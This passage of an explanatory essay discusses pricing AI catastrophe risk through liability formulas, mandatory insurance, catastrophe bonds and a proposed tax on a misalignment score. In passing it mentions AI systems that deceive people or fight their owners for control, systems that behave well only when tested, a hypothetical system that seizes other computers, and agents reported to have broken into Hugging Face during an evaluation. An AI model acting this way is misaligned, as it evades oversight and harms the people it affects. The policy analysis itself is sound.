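The damages owed are (*H* + *M*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm done, *M* is a fixed sum, *F* is a multiplier above 1, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs helped cause the harm. The signs include a system that improves itself, deceives people or fights its owners for control. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, an accident that did $9 million of harm and involved four signs would result in $810 million in damages. With *F* at 10, the damages would be $100 billion. Lawmakers choose *F*, which has the same role as the probability of catastrophe in Weil's calculation.

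### What insurers and investors can price

Hanson would also make developers insure against these damages. Insurers would then have to estimate the risk with their own money at stake, and the premium would work like a tax. Unlike a flat charge on compute, it would be lower for careful developers.

So far, many insurers have been reluctant to quote a price for AI risk. In late 2025 several of them, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. An insurer can survive one very large claim, but a fault in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once. If a government required cover that no insurer sells, the requirement would amount to a ban.

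The US government faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act requires operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and it caps their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion per accident. Congress decides who pays for damage above the cap.

A similar cap for AI would produce a small price. If a developer with 1.7 million H100s had to insure against a $16 billion loss, and the insurer thought a full claim had a 1% chance each year, the premium would have to be at least $160 million. Spread over a year of continuous use, that is about one cent per GPU-hour. The premium reflects losses only up to $16 billion, and extinction would cost 600,000 times as much.

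Catastrophe bonds let investors take on risks that insurers won't. Buyers of a hurricane bond, for example, earn high interest but lose their money if a storm of a certain size arrives. The extra interest shows roughly how likely investors think the event is, although they usually want more than their expected loss. If a bond that defaulted after a $50 billion AI accident paid six percentage points more than a safe bond, and buyers wanted twice their expected loss, the implied chance of such an accident would be 3% a year.

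We could not infer the probability of extinction from the price of a bond that defaulted only if humans went extinct. Investors would lose their money only when they could no longer spend it, so they would treat the bond as safe and accept ordinary interest whether they thought the chance was 1% or 50%. Bets on extinction fail for the same reason, but markets can price accidents that leave people alive to receive a payout.

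A market price for moderate disasters is of limited help, because superforecasters and AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey already roughly agreed about those. They disagreed about how often such disasters would grow into something that kills much of humanity. Someone who wanted a full rate would still have to multiply the market's price by a guess about how often that happens.

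For this reason, the Common Dreams article on Anthropic's share sale asks for more than insurance. It argues for a federal licence that requires independent evaluation before deployment, insurance scaled to plausible harms, and a power to pause training that no computing contract can override. It also suggests personal civil and criminal liability for directors, which neither the company nor its insurers could cover. Limited liability wouldn't protect directors under that rule, but the threat of prosecution wouldn't deter them from risking a catastrophe that left no one to prosecute.

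### Taxing misalignment instead of compute

If compute is a poor proxy, a government could tax a measure of dangerous behaviour instead. Konya and colleagues propose the following tax on AI systems:

tax = revenue × misalignment score

The score runs from 0, for a system that acts entirely as humanity wants, to 1, for one that doesn't do so at all. Revenue is a proxy for the system's effect on the world. A company that earns $50 billion from a system with a score of 0.2 would pay $10 billion. At a score of 1, the tax would take all the revenue. Another suggestion is to make the tax rise faster than the score, so that companies with the worst systems pay disproportionately more.

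To calculate the score, a public body would ask people from every country to vote on statements about the future they want. A language model would predict the consequences of an AI system's actions, and another step would check how well those consequences fit the statements. The body would then have to combine the scores for many people and statements into a single number, but Konya and colleagues leave open how to do this. The method matters because a system could please most people while seriously harming a few.

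Unlike a compute tax, this tax would reward better behaviour, but it would also give developers a reason to train their systems for the test. A system that behaved well only during tests would get a misleadingly low score.

An average score can also understate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a system tries to take control of other computers one time in a thousand and otherwise acts as people want. Its score might be 0.001, so the charge on $50 billion of revenue would be $50 million. If that behaviour carried even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected harm would be $10 billion.

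Revenue does not measure the system's effect in some cases where a compute tax would still work. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue to tax, although anyone could then misuse the model. A model still in testing also earns nothing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so this formula would have charged nothing for that activity, however badly the agents scored.

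The formula's largest gap is that it doesn't cover superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Konya and colleagues explain in a footnote that the cost of a misaligned superintelligence may tend towards infinity, and that they don't know what a tax should look like in that case. They add that a tax affects only developers who care about profit, and that governments and open-source groups may not. As an alternative, they suggest a licence that a developer would keep only while its system's misalignment score stayed below a set threshold. The regulator would have to choose the threshold and trust the score.
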